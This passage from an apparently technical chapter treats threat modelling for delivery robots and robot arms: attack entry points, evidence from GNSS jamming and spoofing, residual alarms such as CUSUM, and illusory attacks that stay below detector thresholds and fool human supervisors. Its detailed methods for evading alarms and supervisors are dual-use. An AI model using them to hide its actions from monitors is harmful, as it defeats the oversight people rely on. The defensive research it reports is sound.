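A norm bound fits a joint encoder with a rated error of 0.001 radians if the threat is the worst possible combination of ordinary errors. The rating supplies $\epsilon$, which comes to 0.7 mm at the tip of the arm for a shoulder error, and there is no attacker who could exceed it. A bound does not fit a printed card left on the table, because the attacker controls a patch of the scene and not the individual pixels. It fits false satellite signals only if the robot has an alarm, and then it should describe what the alarm tolerates. Engineers may still run a norm-bounded test on any of these channels to look for weaknesses, as long as they report it as a stress test and don't present $\epsilon$ as the attacker's limit.

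## Finding where attackers can reach the robot and which routes have been used

Checking a norm bound requires a list of the readings and commands that an attacker could alter. An analyst can draw up this list for the delivery robot by following a parcel from order to doorstep and writing down everything the robot's decisions depend on: the customer's order, the map, the trained models, each sensor, the operator's messages and the commands to the motors. The analyst then notes who could change each item, from where, and when in the robot's life.

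*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by stages in the life of a world model, the part of a robot's software that predicts what will happen next. The stages run from data collection and training, through operation, to memory and software updates. An engineer who lists only what a passer-by can reach will miss attacks by a supplier who ships a tampered model.

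### The first thing the attacker corrupts

The usual names for attacks don't help much with such a list. "Backdoor" names a method, "sensor attack" names a place and "collision" names a result, so one attack can go by all three. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of robots that run on large pretrained models, sort attacks by where the attacker first gets in. They look for the earliest boundary at which the attacker can act directly on something the system represents, such as an image, a position or a plan, and make it untrustworthy. That boundary is the entry point. They write an attack as

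$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle,$$

where $B_0$ is the entry point, $M$ the mechanism, $P$ the path through later parts of the system, and $E$ the final effect.

Here are four attacks on the delivery robot with the same effect: the parcel arrives at the wrong door.

| Entry point | Mechanism | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor signal | A false satellite signal | Position estimate, route, steering |
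| Internal network | A forged message that reports a false position | Position estimate, route, steering |
| Text in the scene | A sign with a false delivery instruction, which the camera reads correctly | Task plan, route, steering |
| Training data | A hidden association between a certain sticker and the wrong door number | Door-number recognition, route, steering |

Sorting these attacks by effect would group them all together, but signing messages on the internal network would stop only the forged message. The robot would still accept the false position from the satellite signal, because its own receiver would sign it.

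The rule also separates two attacks that look alike. Suppose someone leaves a printed card beside the tabletop arm. If the card carries a sentence that the camera reads correctly and the model follows as an instruction, the entry point is the text in the scene. If it instead carries a pattern that makes the model detect a bowl where there is none, the entry point is perception. Better vision would help against the pattern but not against the sentence, because the arm would still lack a rule about whose instructions to follow.

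For cases that are hard to classify, Liu and colleagues provide twelve yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and the first "yes" identifies the entry point. The first question is whether the attacker tampered with training or distribution, and the last is whether the attacker acted directly on the motors. For a false satellite signal, the entry point is the raw sensor signals, because the question about them comes before the one about localisation.

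The forged position message shows a flaw in this procedure. The question about localisation comes before the one about networks, so the answer is "localisation", although the attacker had to breach the network first. Liu and colleagues don't seem to follow the order strictly. For an attack that rewrites messages between a robot and its language model, they list the network before the action interface, although their questions would put the action interface first. In such cases it makes sense to record both and put the network first, because a repair there would keep the attacker out.

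### Twelve places to look

Liu and colleagues distinguish twelve entry points in five groups. The table gives an example of each for the delivery robot, with the number of attack and defence studies they found up to 15 August 2026.

| Group | Entry point | On the delivery robot | Attacks (of 58) | Defences (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Models, training data, suppliers | Pictures that taught it to read door numbers | 16 | 12 |
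| Outside information | User instructions | The delivery order | 15 | 8 |
| | Context and memory | Saved notes from earlier trips | 2 | 2 |
| | Text and signs in the scene | A notice on a gate | 10 | 5 |
| | Perception and sensors | The camera image, the satellite signal | 29 | 20 |
| | World state and localisation | The stored position estimate | 4 | 8 |
| Decisions | Internal reasoning | Intermediate values in a neural network | 12 | 10 |
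| | Plans and goals | The chosen route | 17 | 22 |
| | Action and tool interfaces | The request for 0.3 metres per second | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure | Middleware, networks, cloud services | The link to the remote operator | 6 | 2 |
| | Other robots | A message that a street is closed | 4 | 4 |
| Execution | Motors, stopping, availability | The emergency stop | 5 | 18 |

Half of the attack studies involve perception. Only four involve world state and localisation, and only two involve context and memory, even though a false memory entry could mislead a robot on every later trip.

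A study can be counted in several rows, and the attack column adds up to 149, or about 2.6 rows per study. Most of the rows a study appears in therefore describe the path of the attack, not its entry point. This matters most for the action interface, where all 29 studies also appear in another row, usually because a printed patch or poisoned training data ends up changing the robot's actions. That count is weak evidence of how often researchers have an attacker start at the action interface.

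Liu and colleagues warn that the paper counts measure research attention, not risk, and that perception and action are popular partly because benchmarks for them are easy to build. The counts also reflect the survey's focus on robots that use large pretrained models. None of the 58 titles mentions satellite positioning, the route with the longest record of real interference.

The twelve rows also leave out physical force. Someone who tips the delivery robot over doesn't corrupt an image, plan or message, and "execution" only roughly describes the attack. A threat model for a robot in a public place needs a thirteenth row for people physically handling the robot.

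### Grading the evidence

A list of entry points shows what an attacker could do. To find out which routes deserve attention, it helps to ask how close each has come to real use. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, propose four levels of concreteness for attacks on the AI in cars:

- Level I: researchers have shown the weakness in a kind of model that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection.
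- Level II: they have shown it on a relevant task, such as reading traffic signs.
- Level III: experiments have shown it in a vehicle or a similar test platform.
- Level IV: there is a report of it affecting a vehicle on the road.

The scale works for other robots if "on the road" is changed to "in service", but Level IV needs splitting. Fernández Llorca and colleagues require a reported vulnerability in their text, but an exploit that someone has used in their diagram's caption. A flaw that a researcher has published but nobody has exploited meets only the first condition, so it helps to label each case "IV, disclosed" or "IV, used".

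By this scale, most research on deceiving cars remains far from real road conditions. Fernández Llorca and colleagues tabulate a selection of attacks that mislead a vehicle's models or poison their training. Nine of the eleven entries are at level II and two are at level III, one of those on a small test vehicle. The only cases they place at or near level IV are malfunctions and a crash, which they judge benign or probably benign, and they knew of no poisoning incidents.

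The step from level II to level III is large. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for studies in which an attacker alters the surroundings and the vehicle as a whole fails. Their database search returned 9,748 papers, of which they kept 21. Many of the rest were presumably irrelevant, but 21 is still few for a field with so many attacks on individual models.

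### Interference with satellite positioning

Aircraft and ships provide the best record of real interference with navigation. This interference is either jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal, or spoofing, which imitates it.

The steadiest figures come from airliners' own recordings. According to the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from the airlines' trade association, IATA, aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023, 56.1 times in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 times in 2025. These figures don't depend on pilots filing reports, but a signal can be lost for causes other than interference, such as a solar storm. Many receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover after exposure to interference.

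Spoofing is harder to count because the receiver still outputs a position. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) reports that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, put the number of incidents in 2025 at about 6,000, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* cites a US Federal Aviation Administration figure of 900 reports a day worldwide in June 2025, or about 330,000 a year at that rate. The two agencies may not cover the same airspace, but a more than fiftyfold difference suggests that the totals depend heavily on which agency is counting.

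The trend in GNSS interference is clearer than the total. IATA's annual safety report, as summarised in Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), shows that reported jamming rose by 67% and spoofing by 193% compared with 2023. The problem also extends beyond war zones. *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026), a paper by the airline associations IATA and ALTA for a regional meeting of aviation authorities, describes a significant rise in signal loss over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean since September 2025.

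GNSS interference is also hard to count at sea, because crews report it voluntarily and often don't. UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO) collects reports from merchant ships in waters that include the Red Sea and the Gulf. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) lists 618 reports of interference from the start of the year to late August, and only 24 in the last 30 days. But it also lists 26,358 anomalous positions in a single week from AIS, which ships use to broadcast their positions. In December 2025, UKMTO (2025) noted that it had received one direct report in five weeks and attributed this to a lack of compliance. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a partner organisation, counted more than 600 disruptions around the Strait of Hormuz in 24 hours during the 2026 conflict, as gCaptain reported. By 3 May, JMIC (2026) described the interference there as sporadic and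 below its March level.

The ships also show that an attack through a single entry point can affect several systems. In a survey of mariners in Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf*, 85% of respondents reported effects on the satellite receiver, 75% on AIS, 70% on the electronic chart and 51% on radar. The receiver is the entry point, and the other systems are affected because they take their position or time from it. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* describes ships whose false positions put them on airports and over a nuclear power plant, and cites an estimate of roughly 1,100 affected vessels.

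Most of these crews were bystanders. IATA names military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. Analysts told S&P Global that interference with ships is mostly a side effect of military jamming, apart from isolated cases in which someone targeted a particular ship. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* suggests that Gulf states may be jamming their own shores to divert drones, disrupting local air traffic, shipping and delivery drivers.

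This is a strong precedent for the delivery robot losing its position, but a weak one for a thief leading it to a chosen door. The figures concern aircraft and ships, and a robot between buildings receives signals from fewer distant transmitters than an airliner at cruising height. Its threat model should still include an attacker who has no interest in the robot but jams a whole district for hours and doesn't care who notices. An engineer who assumes that every attacker wants the parcel would miss this case.

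### Cones, thefts and software flaws

Fewer attacks on ground robots have been documented, and many of them involve no deception. In July 2023 a protest group in San Francisco, Safe Street Rebel, immobilised driverless Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cones were real objects, so the protesters didn't need to fool a sensor or know how the software worked. Passers-by have also kicked delivery robots, tipped them over and stolen food from them. The evidence is individual cases and videos, which show that a route works but not how often people use it.

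In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. It allowed someone within radio range to take full control of a robot, and the compromised robot could then attack other robots nearby. This belongs at "IV, disclosed" because the flaw affected products on sale, but the evidence is a disclosure rather than an attack. It still deserves more weight than a laboratory demonstration on a custom-built robot. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that conventional security flaws seem more common in practice than attacks on AI models.

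### No confirmed norm-bounded attack

None of these records contains a confirmed field attack on a robot that used a norm-bounded perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues likewise looked for an attacker who would need one and found none. In 2024, Fernández Llorca and colleagues listed no malicious incidents of any kind and said there is no scientific consensus on a norm-based threat model for cars. The 58 attack studies in the 2026 survey are experiments, mostly in simulation but some on real robots.

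Such attacks may have happened without anyone recognising them. A perturbation too small to see would leave no physical evidence such as a sticker, and investigators might well record the crash as an ordinary malfunction. Poor detection probably does not fully explain the lack of known cases, however, because anyone with the access that such an attack requires has easier ways to cause a crash.

### Comparing the routes

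The table ranks routes to the delivery robot first by precedent, then roughly by how little they require of the attacker. The entries for cost, skill and risk are judgements, and a team that knows its robot should replace them with its own.

| Route | Precedent | Cost and skill | Proximity | Risk of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, tip or rob the robot | IV, used | Almost none | Contact | High: the robot has cameras, and people may be watching |
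| Jam satellite positioning | IV, used, against aircraft and ships | Low | Radio range | Moderate: authorities can trace a transmitter |
| Exploit a software flaw | IV, disclosed | High to find a flaw, low to reuse a published one | Radio range or anywhere | Low |
| Lead the robot astray with false satellite signals | IV for false positions, rarely aimed at one target | High | Radio range, for the whole diversion | Moderate |
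| Leave a written instruction | III | Very low | On the route, beforehand | Low |
| Leave a printed adversarial patch | III | High to design, low to place | On the route, beforehand | Low |
| Poison the training data or the model | III | High | None, but needs access to a supplier | Low |
| Make norm-bounded changes to sensor data | Mostly II | High | Inside the robot's computer | Low, if the break-in goes unnoticed |

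The ranking depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who wants the parcel can simply take it off the robot, just as it is easier to knock over a stop sign than to design an adversarial sticker for it. Someone who wants to divert fifty parcels unnoticed would do better to exploit a software flaw. The risk of being caught can matter more than cost. The protesters in San Francisco used cones, which cost almost nothing, but they wanted publicity. An attacker who wants to remain anonymous may prefer to spend weeks on a method that works from a distance.

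Precedent is also biased towards older technology. Aircraft and ships have relied on satellite positioning for decades, while few robots that follow written instructions work where strangers can reach them, so a lack of incidents is weak evidence that these robots are safe. For the tabletop arm, satellite jamming is irrelevant, and a card with a sentence on it moves near the top of the list because it costs nothing, takes no skill, and researchers have already tried physical text on real robots. Ten of the 58 attack studies involve text and signs in the scene, compared with five of the 61 defence studies.

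## Deciding who or what must fail to notice the attack

A threat model has to state which observer must miss the attack, for how long, and what happens if they notice it. Calling an attack "imperceptible" is little help without saying to whom. For example, everyone in the room can see a printed card beside a robot arm, but the card changes none of the joint readings that the arm's fault monitor checks. Nobody in the street can see a false satellite signal, though a delivery robot's software may find that the reported position disagrees with its wheel measurements.

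### Observers and deadlines

The delivery robot has at least five possible observers. The entries below are illustrations, and the times will differ between robots.

| Observer | What they can see | Time available | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | The robot and the street | Seconds | Step in, report it or walk on |
| Resident | The same gate every day | Weeks | Take down a strange notice |
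| Remote supervisor | The robot's video and its position on a map | Minutes, if already watching | Stop the robot or steer it |
| Fault alarm | Sensor readings and commands | The whole trip | Brake, or ignore a sensor |
| Investigator | Stored logs | Days, after the trip | Repair the flaw, call the police |

An attack only has to stay hidden until it is too late to stop it. Suppose the tabletop arm knocks the cup over two seconds after it starts to move, and the user needs three seconds to realise that something is wrong and press the stop button. The card then has to look harmless before the task starts, but the arm can move as oddly as the attacker likes. A diversion that takes the delivery robot ten minutes has to avoid triggering the alarm or alerting the supervisor for most of that time. If the attacker wants fifty parcels, the attack must also stay hidden from an investigator who reads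 the logs after the first few go missing.

What the supervisor sees depends on where the attacker intervenes. If the attacker replaces the camera images before the robot transmits them, the supervisor and the robot see the same false street. If the attacker alters only the copy that goes to the policy, the supervisor sees the real street and a robot behaving strangely in it. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* points out that people supervise many real robots and aren't fooled by the small perturbations that fool a neural network. Even when such a perturbation reaches the supervisor's screen, the attack can fail because the supervisor still sees the pedestrian whom the noise has hidden from the network.

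Some attackers don't need to hide, such as the protesters with their traffic cones or someone who jams satellite positioning across a whole district. Others may want to set off the alarm. If a robot brakes whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by making them disagree. The threat model has no stealth requirement for these attackers, so it has to limit them in some other way, such as by time, cost or reach. A masked thief is a mixed case, because he doesn't mind people noticing the theft as long as they can't identify him.

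### Alarms that compare readings with predictions

Automatic alarms are the easiest observers to specify, because an engineer has chosen the rule by which they work. Many start from a residual, the difference between what a sensor reports and what a model of the robot predicts:

$$r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k.$$

Here $y_k$ is the reading at step $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is the prediction. The simplest alarm sounds when a single residual exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The delivery robot's alarm for sudden jumps in position works this way.

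A robot usually checks several readings at once, and their normal errors may differ in size and be related to each other. The chi-squared test combines them into a single number,

$$g_k = r_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} r_k,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals in normal operation, a table of how much each one varies and how they vary together. An error counts for more if that reading is normally accurate. If the residuals follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, $g_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so engineers can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate.

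Suppose the delivery robot predicts its east and north coordinates once a second, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 metre each. Then $g_k$ is the squared distance between the predicted and reported positions. With a threshold of 7.0, discrepancies of up to 2.6 metres go undetected, and 3% of readings give a false alarm, which is about one every 33 seconds. To get only one false alarm a day, the engineer has to raise the threshold to 22.7, and discrepancies of up to 4.8 metres then go undetected.

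The chi-squared test in this form looks at each moment separately. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, also keeps a running total of past residuals:

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta).$$

The alarm sounds when the total $S_k$ exceeds $\tau$, and the total then resets to zero. The engineer sets $\delta$ a little above the average size of a normal residual, so the total keeps falling towards zero when nothing is wrong. The total climbs if the residuals stay slightly too large for a long time.

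An attacker who knows these rules can calculate how far each one lets them shift the reported position. Suppose a robot predicts its next position by adding the distance its wheels have rolled to the last reported position, and there is no ordinary noise. An alarm that checks single readings against a threshold of 0.5 metres lets the attacker add 0.5 metres every second, or 30 metres in a minute. CUSUM with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$ lets the attacker add 1.1 metres at once but only 0.1 metres in each later second, or 7 metres in a minute. CUSUM allows a much smaller shift here, but the comparison is unfair if it also gives more false alarms.

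### The greatest harm possible without an alarm

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) shows how to compare alarms fairly. It assumes an attacker who knows the defender's physical model, statistical test and threshold, and who always stays just below the threshold, even if the defender lowers it. The detection rate against such an attacker is 0% by definition, so the usual graph of detections against false alarms can't be used to distinguish good alarms from bad ones.

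Urbina and colleagues replaced it with a graph that plots the greatest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. One alarm is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same number of false alarms. They used the time between false alarms because a false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the alarm makes a decision, as the robot with a false alarm every 33 seconds illustrates. For the delivery robot, the graph could plot metres off course per minute against hours between false alarms.

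Their first results show that a detection rate can mislead. They worked with a room-sized water treatment plant, in which a pump starts adding acid when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. When they faked a high pH reading to keep the pump running, both a single-reading test and CUSUM caught it. CUSUM also caught every random attack they tried, which would give it a detection rate of 100%.

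The next attacks stayed below the alarm's threshold. When the alarm used a linear model of the plant, the attacker needed less than three minutes to bring the pH below 5, where the acid damages the plant's filters. With the best nonlinear model, the attacker needed more than five minutes. The pH eventually fell below 5 with every model, so the better alarm gave the operators about two more minutes.

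Another attack aimed to make a tank overflow. The controller shuts the inlet when the reported water level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker has to make the sensor under-report the level by at least 0.3 metres. A single-reading test prevented this only when its threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM prevented the overflow with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. The researchers measured false alarms over eight hours of normal operation, so that rate is based on roughly three alarms and could easily be off.

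CUSUM also performed better than single-reading tests on data from a large water utility in the United States and in a simulated power grid. Most of the earlier papers that Urbina and colleagues reviewed had nonetheless used those tests. At the utility, an alarm limited the harm further when its model used two signals that normally rise and fall together and the attacker controlled only one of them. By the same logic, a delivery robot gains more from checking its satellite position against its wheel movement than from checking it only against earlier satellite positions.

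An attacker who controls every sensor and motor command can steer the system anywhere while keeping the residuals at zero. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge this, and they name the response to an alarm as one of the biggest open problems. In earlier work, some of them had the controller ignore its sensors after an alarm and rely on predictions, and made sure that a false alarm could never put the plant in an unsafe state. Robot designers also need to check that responding to a false alarm is safe. Braking may be safe on a pavement but dangerous halfway across a road. It may also help a thief, who may find a robot stopped in a quiet alley as useful as one that has gone to the wrong door.

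### Norm-bounded attacks and the robot's own actions

Residual alarms may detect norm-bounded attacks on policies. If the delivery robot drives forward half a metre, the next image should show the gate half a metre closer. An attacker who picks the most damaging noise for each image separately ignores this, so each altered image may not follow from the one before.

Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues made this argument in a 2022 workshop paper, *Illusionary Attacks*, and developed it in a longer version in 2024. They give the agent a model $\mathcal{K}$ of how its beliefs about the world should change after each action. The agent multiplies the probabilities of all the changes it has observed and suspects an attack if the product is zero or below a threshold. Some of their experiments used a small grid with a goal on one square and lava on another. Each action in the grid has only one possible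 result, so a single impossible change exposes the attack.

The model $\mathcal{K}$ may itself be a neural network, which small perturbations can fool. But the attacker would have to fool both the policy and the model with the same perturbation, which Franzmeyer and colleagues consider strictly harder. They also suggest building the check from older vision methods that are not directly vulnerable to such attacks.

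An illusory attack avoids the contradiction by showing the agent a false world that responds to its actions as the real one would. On the grid, the agent sees itself walking to the goal while it is really walking into the lava. To fool a human supervisor as well, the attacker manipulates whole objects and their positions instead of adding pixel noise, and follows rules people expect, such as that a pedestrian doesn't turn into a bin.

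### Detectability as a budget

In the 2022 paper, an attack only had to make each observed sequence likely enough under the agent's model. This requirement is too weak if the robot makes the same trip many times. Suppose a gate on its route is closed at random on one trip in three. If an attacker always shows the gate open, each trip is believable on its own, but the chance of 20 trips in a row without a closed gate is about 0.03%.

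So the 2024 version puts the limit on the probabilities of all possible sequences together. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of whole sequences $\tau$ of observations and actions in normal operation, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under the attack $\nu$. The attacker may do anything that satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho}\left[\ln \frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right] \le \epsilon.$$

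The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. Franzmeyer and colleagues call the attack perfect if the divergence is zero. The symbol $\epsilon$ is also used for norm limits, but here it limits how detectable the attack is, and a single false image may be as far from the true one as the attacker likes.

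The advantage of this budget is that it covers every possible alarm that has only the observed sequence to go on. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability $\alpha$ in a normal episode (one complete run of the task) and misses an attacked one with probability $\beta$. Hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics that deals with such decisions, gives the bound

$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon.$$

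An alarm that mistakenly flags $\alpha = 3\%$ of normal episodes can detect at most about 6% of attacked episodes when $\epsilon = 0.01$. When $\epsilon = 0$, it flags attacked and normal episodes at the same 3% rate.

However, the divergences of independent episodes add up. If the attacker keeps to $\epsilon = 0.01$ per episode for 100 episodes, the total is 1, and the bound no longer rules out an alarm that detects 69% of such attackers from all the episodes together. A detectability budget therefore needs to specify how many episodes it covers, unless the attack is perfect and adds no divergence.

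### The cost of hiding in a two-state example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a problem in which the agent makes one decision. The agent can face two states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. We can represent these with the gate, which is closed on a third of trips and open on the rest. The robot looks at the gate, then either takes a detour or drives on.

| Attack | What the robot observes | Share of trips with a "closed" gate | Average return |
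|---|---|---|---|
| None | The truth | 1/3 | 1 |
| Plain | Always the opposite | 2/3 | 0 |
| Undetectable | "Open" whenever the gate is closed, and "closed" on half of the trips when it is open | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If a wrong action gets no reward, these returns imply a reward of 2 for the correct action in the rarer state and 1/2 in the more common one. Under the undetectable attack, the robot acts correctly only when the gate is open and looks open. This happens on a third of trips, so the robot's return is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The plain attack removes the whole return of 1 and the undetectable one removes 5/6, so the attacker gives up surprisingly little damage by staying hidden.

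The plain attack has a divergence of $\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2$, or about 0.231 nats per trip. For example, an alarm that sounds as soon as the robot has seen the gate closed five more times than open would take 15 trips on average to detect this attack. Without an attack, the chance that it ever sounds is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. Fifteen trips is probably enough time for a thief to steal one parcel, but not fifty.

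The 2024 paper gives the divergence of the plain attack as about 0.11 instead of 0.231, without explaining the figure. The difference may come from scaling, since averaging over two time steps would give 0.116 and using base-10 logarithms would give 0.100. At 0.11 nats per trip, a similar test would need about 32 trips, but the probabilities in the example support 0.231.

### Experiments with illusory attacks

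For larger problems, the researchers used four standard simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and making a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a one-legged hopper move forward. The older attacks in the comparison were a minimum-norm attack, which they could apply only to CartPole, and a learned attack based on the state-adversarial model of Zhang and colleagues. The alarm was trained on normal runs to give each step an anomaly score, and a CUSUM rule applied to these scores raised false alarms in about 3% of normal episodes.

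The perfect attack replaces the true starting position with its mirror image, so that a pole leaning left appears to lean right. From then on, it shows the agent a simulation that starts from the false position and responds to the agent's actions, instead of the real system. The agent sees itself balancing the pole while the real one falls over. Because the starting positions are distributed symmetrically, the false runs are as likely as real ones.

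The other illusory attack was trained by trial and error, with a penalty for observations that departed from the task's physics. Its norm limit was 0.2 on the scale of normalised observations, the same as for the older attacks, while the perfect attack's limit was 1. The table shows the average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes that set off the alarm.

| Task | No attack | Learned norm-bounded attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
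|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The alarm detected the norm-bounded attack in nearly every episode and the illusory attacks in hardly any. It also detected the minimum-norm attack in every CartPole episode. With a smaller norm limit of 0.05, the alarm still detected the older attacks in 76% to 100% of episodes. At that limit, the minimum-norm attack on CartPole was nearly harmless, with a reward of 485 out of 500, but the alarm still detected it in 87% of episodes.

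Avoiding detection barely reduced the attack's damage in CartPole but reduced it substantially for the runner and the hopper. The perfect attack lowered the hopper's reward by less than a third. However, a mirrored start is only one way to build a perfect attack, and others might do more damage.

The learned illusory attack's low detection rates may not hold for other alarms, because the researchers adjusted its $\epsilon$ to this alarm's sensitivity in each task. On HalfCheetah, attacked runs set off the alarm less often than normal runs did, so they may have looked too regular. An alarm that also reacts to unusually low anomaly scores might catch them, but changing the alarm would not help against the perfect attack.

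Franzmeyer and colleagues also calculated scores in which the attacker gets no credit for an episode that the alarm flags. The older attacks score almost nothing on this measure, but it assumes that an alarm undoes the harm. In CartPole the agent earns one point per time step, so its score of about nine under the norm-bounded attack means that the pole fell after about nine steps. To prevent the fall, an alarm would have to sound and something would have to catch the pole within those nine steps.

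Ten graduate-level students then watched a normal run and judged whether short clips showed the same system. They marked 81% of clips under the learned norm-bounded attack as suspicious and 83% under the minimum-norm attack, but only 32% under the illusory attack, against 34% of normal clips. The study clearly shows that people can see the older attacks at this norm limit, but it is weaker evidence that they can't see illusory ones. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference between illusory and normal clips, the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and the students, who suspected a third of normal clips, were not trained supervisors.

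The researchers also tested whether existing defences help an agent keep working under the older attacks. One was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations so that small deliberate changes matter less. They report that it improved performance by 61% on average at the smaller norm limit and by 15% at 0.2. The paper's text gives the smaller limit as both 0.02 and 0.05, and the tables have 0.05.

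The detailed results make the 61% figure doubtful. Against the learned attack, smoothing reduced the damage from 85% to 50% of the maximum at the small limit, and from 87% to 72% at 0.2. The only 61-point difference is for the minimum-norm attack, where the damage appears to rise with smoothing, from 3% to 64%. Smoothing does seem to help less against larger perturbations, but the reduction in damage probably shrinks from 35 points to 15.

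### What the attacker needs for an illusion

All these attacks took place in simulation, where the attacker could read the true state, replace every number the agent observed, and use the exact rules by which the simulated world changes. Training a learned illusory attack took 10 to 20 hours on one ordinary graphics card, so computing power is no obstacle, but access and knowledge are. Nobody has an exact model of how pedestrians on a real pavement will react to a delivery robot, and an attacker whose model is slightly wrong has a divergence above zero that grows with every minute.

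The attacker may also be unable to reach some sensors. Franzmeyer and colleagues call these sensors "realism feedback". Their example is a rescue robot whose cameras are under attack but whose internal accelerometers are not. If the false video shows a smooth road and the accelerometer registers a kerb, the mismatch exposes the attack. This agrees with what Urbina and colleagues found for pairs of related signals at the water utility. A threat model that assumes an illusory attack should therefore list which sensors the attacker controls. If it lists all of them, it should explain how that is possible, for example because the main computer is compromised.

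### Attacks that work on a victim who knows

Noticing an attack doesn't help if the victim can do nothing about it. Franzmeyer and colleagues show that even an agent that knows exactly how its attacker behaves generally can't find its best policy, because the problem is too large to solve feasibly. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) presents an attack that would work even on an agent with unlimited computing power.

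Lu and colleagues' attack takes place during training and falsifies what the agent learns about how the world responds to its actions. Earlier attacks of this kind often replaced the true rules $X$ with fixed false rules $Y$, but an agent that knows of such an attack may be able to infer $X$ from $Y$. Lu and colleagues instead choose $Y$ at random, with probabilities that minimise the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, the amount that one variable reveals about the other, while keeping the average cost of the changes within a budget.

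In one example, an attacker sends probing drones to find out whether a defender has a strong air defence, which the attacker considers 50% likely. If the defender has one, it switches it on for the probes with a probability of one half. If not, it borrows one with the same probability. The probes are equally likely to meet a defence in both cases, so the attacker's estimate stays at 50% even if it knows the defender's strategy.

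The paper proves a lower limit on the loss. Let $P_e$ be the probability that the best possible guess at the true rules is wrong, and assume that each set of rules has its own best policy and that any other policy costs at least $c$. Then the expected loss $R$ satisfies

$$R \ge c\,P_e, \qquad H(P_e) + P_e \log|\Omega(X)| \ge H(X) - I(X;Y),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty and $|\Omega(X)|$ is the number of possible rules. In the drone example $I(X;Y)$ is zero, and the formula gives an error probability of at least 23%. The real figure is 50%, so the bound is correct but loose.

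The attacker can carry out the attack by choosing a random relabelling of the states and applying it to everything the agent observes during training. This requires no knowledge of the true rules. The method suits a problem with a short list of separate states better than a robot with cameras, where consistently swapping one place for another would mean replacing whole images.

Lu and colleagues describe the attack as effective whatever defence the agent uses, but their proof covers an agent whose only information is the false rules and its prior knowledge. A company that discovers the attack before selling the robot can discard the training data and retrain somewhere the attacker cannot reach. The attack can therefore work on a robot that knows it was attacked, but only if its developers don't notice the attack before the robot is in service.

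## Printed patches, painted textures and altered objects

An attacker can make a robot arm choose the wrong movement by leaving a printed card beside it, without interfering with the software or the camera, which still records the scene accurately. The attacker can change this small part of the scene as much as they like, but can't change the rest and doesn't control the camera's angle, the light or the arm's position. By contrast, a norm bound describes an attacker who makes tiny changes everywhere in the image.

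Researchers usually write the picture with the card in it as

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot R(p, v).$$

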